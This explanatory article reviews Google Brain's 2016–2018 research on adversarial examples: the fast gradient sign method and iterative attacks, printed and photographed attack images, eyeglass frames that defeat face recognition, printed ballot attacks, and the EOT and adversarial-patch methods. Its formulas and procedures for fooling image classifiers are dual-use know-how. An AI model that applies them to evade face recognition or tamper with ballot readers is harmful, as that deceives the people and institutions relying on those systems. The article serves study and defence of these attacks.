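# Google Brain's work on physical adversarial attacks, patches and reprogramming, with the CleverHans library and the NIPS 2017 contest

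## What was known about adversarial examples when Google Brain took them up?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs changed so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong, but an image-recognition program confidently misidentifies them. Google Brain, a deep-learning research group inside Google, worked intensively on adversarial examples between 2016 and 2018. Its researchers and their collaborators printed adversarial images and photographed them, designed a sticker that controls a classifier's output in any scene, used a frame of coloured noise around an image to make a classifier do a different task, and tested whether some of these images also mislead people. They also helped write CleverHans, a shared software library of attacks, and ran a contest between attacks and defences at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a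 leading machine-learning conference. Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023.

By the middle of 2016, researchers outside Brain, some of them elsewhere in Google, had discovered and named adversarial examples, found a way to produce adversarial images with a single calculation, and shown that an image built to fool one model often fools another. Nearly all of that work was done digitally, with the attacker giving the model a file and controlling every number in it.

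### Classifiers, probabilities and loss

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) used images of 299 by 299 pixels, each of which holds 268,203 numbers. An image classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for every class it has learned, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

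The classifiers that matter here are neural networks, long chains of simple numerical operations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights. Developers run the network on images with known labels, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's probabilities are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

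J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

Here X is the image and y is its correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. An attacker uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

Most of Brain's experiments used ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many classes are narrow (one is the Chesapeake Bay retriever), so a network can miss the exact label without being far off. Researchers therefore report two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's most probable class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five most probable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a network design that recurs throughout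 Brain's work, to 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are not used in training.

### Perturbations and kinds of attack

Researchers have not always agreed on how small the change to an image must be. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe an adversarial example as a sample modified "very slightly". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a misunderstanding to require that the change be imperceptible, because no image could then count as adversarial for a person. Their wider usage suits the subject better, since a bright sticker on a table is easy to see. To define a mistake, they assumed that a photograph keeps its original label after a small change. Researchers call an image adversarial if it was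 built to fool a model, even if it fails, and they count how often such images succeed.

The change itself is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the usual limit on its size. No pixel value may move by more than ε:

|X_adv − X| ≤ ε, for every pixel value

Mathematicians call the largest change to any single value the L∞ norm of the perturbation, so papers call a cap on it an L∞ limit. With ε = 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. All 268,203 values may change at once, each by at most 16. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at 16 or below in their printing experiments because viewers see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit and replaced one region of the image.

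A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "toaster". In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes black-box attackers who can send the model inputs and see its outputs from those who must prepare the attack without querying the model.

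### From spam filters to a panda

Researchers were deceiving classifiers before the term "adversarial examples" existed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam e-mail past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used the gradient of a classifier's score to disguise handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, and the method worked on neural networks as well as on simpler models. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a deep network's answer, and for every image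 they tried they found one that a person could hardly see. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this slow search with a single step. The field's standard illustration comes from that paper. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a photograph that a Google network labelled correctly as a panda and, after the perturbation, with high confidence as a gibbon.

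### The fast method

That single step is the fast gradient sign method, or fast method for short:

X_adv = X + ε·sign(∇J(X, y))

The term ∇J(X, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Computing the whole gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

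Three pixel values with invented gradients show the arithmetic, for ε = 8:

| Old value | Gradient | Sign | Change | New value | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.020 | +1 | +8 | 128 | 0.16 |
| 64 | −0.010 | −1 | −8 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 200 | +0.005 | +1 | +8 | 208 | 0.04 |

The estimated rise in the loss is 0.28, which would lower the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to about 0.68. Raising all three values by 8 is a change of the same size under the L∞ limit, but it would add only 0.12, because the change to the middle pixel would lower the loss. The fast method avoids this cancellation. On a full image the sum has 268,203 terms, so even tiny gradients can have a large combined effect. If they averaged one millionth in magnitude, ε = 8 would still add about 2.1 to the loss and lower the probability from 0.9 to roughly 0.1.

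This estimate treats the gradient as constant over the whole step, but in a real network the gradient changes. In their paper on large-scale training, Kurakin and colleagues reported that the fast method produced a top-1 error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet whether ε was 2 or 32, so a larger step did little to strengthen the attack. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one cause more errors. The fast method also has a targeted form. The attacker replaces y with the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

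On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a far larger ε of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255). People can still read the altered digits, but one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Transfer

The fast method needs the model's weights, but it isn't confined to white-box attacks, because adversarial examples often fool models they weren't made for. Researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six models and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs. Digits made for the smaller of two similar networks fooled the larger 6.6% of the time, and digits made for the larger fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time. These rates are modest, but random damage to the images doesn't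 explain them, because stronger random noise never fooled either network.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack models that they could reach only over the internet. They started with a small set of inputs, asked the remote model to label them, and trained a substitute network on the results. They then shifted each input in a direction in which the substitute's output changed quickly, asked for labels again, and retrained. After several rounds, the substitute's class boundaries roughly matched the remote model's, and the researchers ran an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. For models hosted by Amazon and Google, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those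 two attacks took 800 label queries. The researchers had set up the models under their own accounts, so they were testing the companies' training services rather than breaking into live products. Even so, the results made it hard to argue that keeping a model's weights secret is enough to protect it.

### Adversarial training

The most natural defence is to train on the attack. In adversarial training the developer generates fresh adversarial examples against the current state of the network at every step and teaches the network their correct labels alongside those of clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight:

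loss = ½·J(X, y) + ½·J(X_adv, y)

Training on attacked digits cut the error rate on digits attacked with the fast method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits. The improvement came from training on changes in the worst direction, because training on noisy images in general did next to nothing.

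Before late 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet by replacing half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, drawing a new ε at random for each. Under a one-step attack with ε = 16, top-1 accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. An attack that took many small steps towards the class the network considered least likely reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 1.5%. The training had made the network resistant to one type of attack, and later work traced part of the apparent gain to gradient masking, in which useful gradients are hidden from the attacker but the model's errors remain.

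### What nobody had tested by mid-2016

All the neural-network attacks described so far assume that the attacker can give the model exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues, in their account of the contest, call this a digital attack. An example is uploading a specially made image file to a web service. In a physical attack, the attacker can only put something in front of a camera, and the angle, distance and light change the pixel values the model receives.

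There was good reason to doubt that a small perturbation would survive being printed and photographed. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) observe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that some perturbations are too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Rounding alone can sometimes defeat the original search method of 2013, and a printer and a phone camera disturb pixel values much more than rounding does. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign, but they did so by altering a picture of the sign. They described putting stickers or paint on a real sign only as a conceivable next step.

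The abstract of "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" somewhat overstates the paper's novelty by saying that "all previous work" assumed direct access to the model's input. The introduction limits the claim to adversarial examples for neural networks. Other systems had already been fooled physically. Matsumoto and colleagues had deceived fingerprint readers with moulded fakes before 2004, and Carlini and colleagues had played sounds that phones obeyed as commands but people could not understand. A footnote also credits Dileep George with noticing, in less systematic trials, that images with no recognizable subject could be given a specific label even when photographed. It was still unknown whether very small perturbations to ordinary photographs would also fool a classifier in the physical world.

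The papers on this question and the questions that followed it came out under mixed affiliations. Ian Goodfellow, an author on most of them, is listed at the University of Montreal in 2013, at Google in 2014, at OpenAI in the two 2016 papers with Kurakin and Samy Bengio, and at Google Brain in 2018.

| First posted | Work | Subject | Affiliations as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* | Printed and photographed images | Kurakin and Bengio: Google Brain; Goodfellow: OpenAI |
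| October 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, CleverHans technical report | Shared library of attacks | Google Brain and 16 other institutions (in the revision for version 2.1.0) |
| November 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* | Adversarial training on ImageNet | Kurakin and Bengio: Google Brain; Goodfellow: OpenAI |
| December 2017 | Brown and colleagues, *Adversarial Patch* | Printable stickers | No institution; google.com e-mail addresses |
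| February 2018 | Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | Effects on people | Google Brain, Stanford, UC Berkeley, Pennsylvania State University |
| April 2018 | Kurakin and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* | The NIPS 2017 contest | Organisers Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio: Google Brain; entrants: Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins, Yale and several companies, with one independent scholar |
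| June 2018 | Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* | Making a classifier do another task | All three authors: Google Brain |

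## Does an adversarial image still work after it is printed and photographed?

Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photos to Inception v3. This was a white-box attack, because they had used the same network to compute the perturbations. They did not adjust the images for the printer or the camera. Many of the images still fooled the network. The number depended heavily on the attack method, and the method that worked best on digital files held up worst after printing.

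### The two iterative attacks

The experiment compared the fast method with two attacks that take many small steps, both of which the paper introduced. The basic iterative method (BIM) applies the fast method over and over:

X₀ = X

X_(N+1) = Clip( X_N + α·sign(∇J(X_N, y)) )

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one unit. After every step, the Clip function keeps each value within ε of the original image and between 0 and 255. The attacker then recomputes the gradient for the altered image and takes another step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16, 10 at ε = 8 and 5 at ε = 4. At ε = 16, a value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in 16 steps, which leaves four to spare. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, to limit the amount of computation.

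If a pixel's value is 120 and ε = 16, the fast method changes it to 104 or 136. Under BIM, the gradient may point up in 12 of the 20 steps and down in the other 8, so the value ends at 124. BIM therefore produces a finer pattern, in which many pixels change by much less than ε.

The other new attack aims at a particular wrong answer. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more striking errors than the confusion of one breed of sled dog with another. They picked the class that the network considered least probable for the clean image, y_LL, and stepped towards it, as in the targeted form of the fast method:

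X_(N+1) = Clip( X_N − α·sign(∇J(X_N, y_LL)) )

The least probable class is usually very unlike the true one, so this least-likely-class method might make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane. It used the same step size and number of steps as BIM.

The iterative attacks were clearly stronger on digital files. Across all 50,000 validation images, BIM caused more misclassifications than the fast method at every ε below 48, and the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images at quite small values of ε.

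### From file to paper and back

Kurakin and colleagues printed several pairs of clean and adversarial images on each sheet, with a QR code in every corner, at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh MP C5503. They photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. Software then found the four QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each image at its original size. If it missed a code, they discarded the whole photo. This removed at most 10% of the images in any condition, and usually 3% to 6%.

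They deliberately did not control lighting, angle or distance, to test whether small variations would ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. But the variations were mild, because they took every photo in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

The researchers ran each of the three attacks at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 102 images per condition. In one set of trials, they drew the images at random. In the other, which they called the prefiltered case, they selected images as a careful attacker would. They kept an image only if the network classified the clean file correctly, left the correct class out of its top five answers for the adversarial file, and gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.8.

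### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack printing undoes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

d = (images right when clean, wrong when attacked, and right again after the photo) ÷ (images right when clean and wrong when attacked)

Suppose the network classifies eight of ten clean images correctly and the attack fools it on six of those eight. If the network classifies two of those six adversarial images correctly after they are printed and photographed with a phone, the destruction rate is 2/6, or 33%. The two images it got wrong from the start do not count.

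In calculating the destruction rate, an attack counts as surviving whenever the network misclassifies the photo, even if a dull print would have caused the same error without any perturbation. The rate therefore needs to be read next to the accuracy on photos of clean images, which the paper also reports.

| Attack | ε | Clean images, photos | Adversarial images, digital | Adversarial images, photos | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
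|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast | 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Fast | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Fast | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM | 8 | 72.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| BIM | 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| BIM | 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
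| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The first three columns of percentages give top-1 accuracy on randomly chosen images.

### Were two thirds of the images really fooled by the attack?

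Kurakin and colleagues got their best result with the fast method at ε = 16, where they said an attacker could expect about two thirds of the images to be misclassified. The network did misclassify 63.6% of the photos of adversarial images, but it also misclassified 20.2% of the photos of clean images, so the attack itself added about 43 percentage points. The top-5 error rate rose from 8.1% to 32.3%, or about 24 points.

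The samples were also small. The percentages for this condition are consistent with 99 usable photos out of 102, which gives the 63.6% a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points either way. The margin on the 43 points is roughly 10 to 12. That effect is far too large to be chance, but the exact fraction is uncertain, and differences of a few points between rows of the table mean little. Each condition also used its own random draw of images, and accuracy on the clean digital files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%.

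The least-likely-class attack also looks much weaker when measured against clean photos. At ε = 16, it cut the network's accuracy to 1.0% on digital files but only to 60.0% on photos, 11 points below the accuracy on clean photos. At ε = 8 and below, the gap was between 1 and 7 points, so the printed attack did little more harm than the printing itself. The tables report only accuracy, so they do not show how often a photo kept the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

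Even for the fast method at ε = 16, where accuracy was almost identical before and after printing, the classification of some images changed. The destruction rate was 12.5%, which would fit about 6 out of 48 images being classified correctly again in the photo. Roughly as many others must have been classified correctly as digital files and then misclassified in the photo.

### Why the stronger attacks survived worse

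Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle relationships between pixel values that printing and photography disturb. This is plausible because each step of BIM responds to the exact image the previous step produced, so the final pattern fits one precise set of pixel values. The fast method's one-step pattern is cruder and larger, so more of it remains after some damage.

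Kurakin and colleagues expected the attacks to work better in the prefiltered trials, which used only images on which the attack had already succeeded with high confidence. This held for the fast method: at ε = 16 the destruction rate fell to 5.1%, and the network misclassified about 95% of the photos. But the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The researchers infer that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed.

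Selection could also explain part of this. The fast method seldom produces a confident error that pushes the correct class out of the top five, so the images that pass its filter are probably unusually easy to fool. The iterative attacks produce such errors on most images, so their filter mainly removes photographs that were already hard for the network to classify. The images that remain are easier to classify, which makes it harder to keep the network fooled after they are printed and photographed. The results for clean photos fit this explanation. In the prefiltered trials, the network classified 77% to 89% of them correctly for the fast method and 89% to 96% for the two iterative attacks.

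With prefiltering, the errors that BIM added at ε = 16 rose from about 24 percentage points to about 33. Accuracy on the adversarial photos was still higher for prefiltered images (60.0%) than for random ones (49.0%), because accuracy on the clean photos was also higher, by 20 points. For the least-likely-class method, the added errors went from 11 points to 8, too small a change to interpret at this sample size.

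### Blur, noise, compression and brightness

Printing and photographing an image changes it in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 images with ε = 16 and applied one artificial change at a time.

Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial images. The destruction rate stayed below 5% for the fast method and BIM, and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression had a much larger effect, with rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. None of the changes stopped every adversarial image from working, and images made with the fast method again survived most often.

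This pattern makes sense because an adversarial perturbation consists largely of differences between nearby pixels. Brightening a picture raises neighbouring values together, which preserves those differences. Blur averages neighbours, so a change of +16 next to a change of −16 cancels out. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation.

Compression is still not a reliable defense. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) ran a similar test on three detectors of AI-generated images, with ε between 2 and 8. Light JPEG compression weakened the attacks a little. Heavier compression made the detectors less accurate, and that loss outweighed the benefit.

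### A phone app that the attack was not built for

All the figures so far come from tests on the same network that the attacker used to make the images. Kurakin and colleagues also held printed pages in front of the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that runs a different classifier. The app correctly labelled a clean picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but mislabelled two adversarial versions. They repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event.

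"Adversarial examples in the physical world" shows that a black-box attack through a camera is possible, but it gives no success rate for this attack, since it tested only several images and published no count. The paper goes too far when it says that transfer would "trivially" extend its main results to black-box attacks. An image has to survive both the printer and the change of model, and some attacks fail at each step.

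### Glasses designed for the camera

Kurakin and colleagues called their results a lower bound, because an attacker who took the camera into account should do better. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina were already designing attacks that did so. *Accessorize to a Crime*, which they presented in October 2016, describes printed eyeglass frames that fool face-recognition networks. They had submitted the paper to a conference before Kurakin's printing experiment appeared.

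They started with subtle changes to a whole face. These worked every time on digital images, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. They concluded that such an attack was unlikely to work physically, so they switched to changing a small area as much as they liked.

The printing experiment shows that this inference was too pessimistic for ImageNet photographs, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that all 268,203 values in an image have gradients of the same size. A perturbation that moves every value by 2 in the direction of its gradient has a combined effect of 268,203 × 2, or about 536,000 units. Independent printing errors raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. With a typical error of 45, which Sharif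 and colleagues' average and spread imply, the total is about 518 × 45, or 23,000 units, far less than the perturbation's effect. But real printing errors are not independent. A printer and a camera that smooth out fine detail also remove part of the perturbation, which would explain why so many attacks at ε = 2 still failed.

For the glasses, Sharif and colleagues searched for a colour pattern r that minimises

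Σ loss(x + r, target) + 0.15·TV(r) + 0.25·NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photos of the wearer, so that the pattern works for more than one pose. During the search they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip. TV stands for total variation, a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly. NPS is a non-printability score, for which they printed a palette of colours, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 printable colours. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from those 30 colours, so it is zero if the printer can reproduce the colour exactly. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6% of the face image.

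Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test them on two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. When the goal was only to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in 80% to 100% of the photos. The standard frames never stopped the smaller network from recognizing one man, who was the only person wearing glasses in its training photos. He needed larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

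The success of impersonation depended on the target. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photos and as the actor John Malkovich in all of them. Two other pairings, targeting Colin Powell and Clive Owen, worked only about 16% of the time. The network's operator can make the attack harder by rejecting low-confidence answers. With a threshold that still accepted 92% of genuine users, the success rate for impersonating Jovovich dropped to 48.48%, and the rates for Powell and Owen fell to zero.

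These numbers are not directly comparable with those for printed photographs, because each comes from one person in one session of 30 to 50 photos, taken at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. But the two studies show a trade-off. Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel slightly and used almost no computing time. The glasses changed few pixels by a lot, and one pattern took up to four and a half hours to compute on a laptop. The team that made the glasses also fooled Face++, a commercial face-recognition service whose weights they could not see, but only with digital images.

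The glasses have had many successors. In 2018 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues improved on the original attack in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, using pictures of real eyeglasses to train a network to design adversarial ones. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, treats the 2016 glasses as the foundation for physical attacks on such systems, including later ones that used patterned fabric masks and 3D-printed shapes worn on the face.

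### The 2024 rerun

Eight years after the original experiment, Xu, Szyller and colleagues, a team mostly at Intel, repeated it on a very small scale in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). They used six ImageNet photographs, a Canon colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, another standard classifier. They tried the fast method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM with a random starting point, in 12 steps of size 1. According to their summary, printing "destroyed" the perturbations of these plain attacks.

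Their own counts are less dramatic. The network classified five of the six clean photos correctly. The table shows how many of the six adversarial photos it classified correctly. The "plain" columns are for attacks computed on digital files alone, and the other columns are for attacks designed to allow for the effects of the printer and camera.

| ε | Fast, plain | Fast, through the printer | PGD, plain | PGD, through the printer |
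|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At ε = 16, the network correctly classified two of the six plain fast method images before printing and two of six afterwards, and this 33% accuracy is close to the 2016 figure of 36%. Plain PGD did lose strength, since the network classified none of its digital images correctly but got two of the photos right. With six images, two correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%, so the rerun can neither confirm nor overturn the earlier figures. The two papers differ mainly in what they compare. Kurakin and colleagues asked whether a substantial share of the attacks survives, which it does. Xu and colleagues compared the printed attacks with the near-perfect digital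 ones, and by that standard the loss is large.

Xu and colleagues' main contribution is an attack that accounts for the printer and camera. This requires a gradient through both devices, which nobody can compute exactly, so they used a straight-through estimator. They printed the current version of the image, photographed it and computed the gradient on the photo. Then they applied the sign of that gradient to the digital file, as if the printer and camera had passed on every change unaltered. That is only approximately true, but the attack uses only the sign, and a pixel that is brighter in the file will normally be brighter in the photo too. They had to print a new page for every step, 113 pages in all.

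With this method, PGD reduced accuracy on the photos to zero at ε = 4, a change people can hardly see. So the 2016 result was indeed a lower bound, at least for six images on one printer and one phone. Xu and colleagues conclude that practitioners shouldn't rely on image distortion in a camera system as a defence.

### Later evidence from ballots and patches

No one seems to have repeated the experiment at full size on ImageNet photographs. The closest is a larger test on a much simpler task. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dishonest printing company could produce ballots with bubbles that look empty but that a machine-learning classifier reads as marked. They attacked six classifiers, printed the bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. At ε = 16, all six classifiers misread all 500 attacked bubbles in digital form.

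After printing, the attack no longer worked on two of the classifiers, a small convolutional network and the larger VGG-16, which read every bubble correctly. ResNet-20 read 96.2% correctly. Twins and CaiT, which are vision transformers, a newer type of network, read 84.4% and 13.6% correctly. The simplest model, a linear support vector machine, got none right. A model's vulnerability to the digital attack did not predict its accuracy after printing, as Twins had been among the most vulnerable on digital files.

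Two features of the set-up made it harder for a perturbation to survive than in 2016. A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which adds a lot of noise to a faint perturbation. Mahmood and colleagues also passed each scan through a noise-removing network that they had not accounted for when designing the attack. They point out that even a low success rate could matter in an election, since misreading 5% of the bubbles might change the result of a close race.

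Later papers often treat printing as a much greater obstacle than these results justify. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and photos of their printed versions, and concludes that attackers must compute patches in the physical world to be sure of success. That percentage includes even the smallest pixel changes, so it is weak evidence about whether an attack still works. In 2016, attacks made with the fast method still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone, although they had been computed without either device. Computing an attack through the real equipment makes it stronger, as the six-image test showed, but many attacks work without it.

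A more serious gap is the limited range of camera positions tested. Kurakin and colleagues pointed the phone straight at the page, Sharif and colleagues fixed the distance, and Mahmood and colleagues used a flatbed-like geometry in which the paper cannot tilt. *AdvScene* (2026) finds that most studies of physical attacks still report results for a handful of viewpoints or distances. Someone walking past a printed picture sees it from a continuous range of viewpoints and distances. Later attackers, including those who targeted road signs, had to optimise their patterns over many viewpoints at once.

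## How can one printed sticker make a classifier ignore everything else in view?

To make a pattern that works from many viewpoints, an attacker has to include those viewpoints in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), at MIT and a group called LabSix, developed a general way to do this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. A few months later, Brown and colleagues at Google extended the method from one object to any scene. Their sticker made a classifier report a toaster in a photo of a banana.

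### Averaging over many views

An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen class for one exact image. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method of Athalye's team, raises the average over many versions of that image. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log p(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image and t is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change in brightness or camera noise. The attacker chooses a range of transformations, and E is the average over random draws from that range. The term d measures how different the altered and original versions look to a person, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

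The attacker can't average over infinitely many views, so at every step they draw a fresh sample of views, compute the gradient for each and move in the average direction. This requires a gradient through the transformation itself. For a 3D object in a given pose and lighting, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant, so the software can calculate how each spot of colour on the surface affects the classifier's answer.

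Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. They applied 1,000 random transformations to each altered image, and Inception v3 classified 96.4% of the resulting views as the target class. For 200 simulated 3D objects the average was 83.4%, and the rate was far lower for some objects.

They then printed two objects in colour. The printer reproduced colours badly, so they added random colour errors to the range of transformations, along with lighting from half to double the normal brightness. They walked around each object and took 100 photos:

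| Object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't choose the attack's target class, it often chose a related one, calling the turtle a revolver or a holster and the baseball "coffee". Two objects are a small sample, and the gap between their results suggests that a third could have come out quite differently. The attack was white-box. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the results are weak evidence about an object seen from much nearer or farther away.

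Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A pattern that must work at any size and in any scene therefore has to be easy to see.

### From one object to any scene

The turtle's pattern works only on that turtle. Brown and colleagues wanted a pattern that an attacker could prepare without knowing what else would be in the picture. They defined an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies the transformation t (a rotation or a change of size) to the patch p and then pastes the result onto the image x at location l. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

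E[ log p(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where the average now runs over training images, locations and transformations. There is no λ term, because the patch does not have to resemble anything. The reasons why an attacker might not care about being noticed belong to a later section.

A single training step to make the network see a "toaster" might start with the software randomly picking a photo of a dog, a spot in the upper left corner, a rotation of 10 degrees and a size of one tenth of the image. It rotates and shrinks the patch and pastes it onto the photo at that spot. The network gives "toaster" a probability of 0.02, whose logarithm is −3.9. A backward pass computes the gradient of that logarithm for every pixel of the combined picture. The software discards the gradients for the photo, which the attacker cannot alter, and traces the rest back through the shrinking and rotation to the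 patch's own pixels. It then changes each of those pixels slightly in the direction that makes "toaster" more probable. The next step uses a different photo, spot and angle.

Training maximises the average logarithm of the target's probability, which strongly favours a patch that works moderately well everywhere over one that fails badly in some scenes. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 in one scene and 0.01 in another, while a second patch gives it 0.5 in both. Their average probabilities are almost the same, 0.46 and 0.50, but their average logarithms are −2.36 and −0.69.

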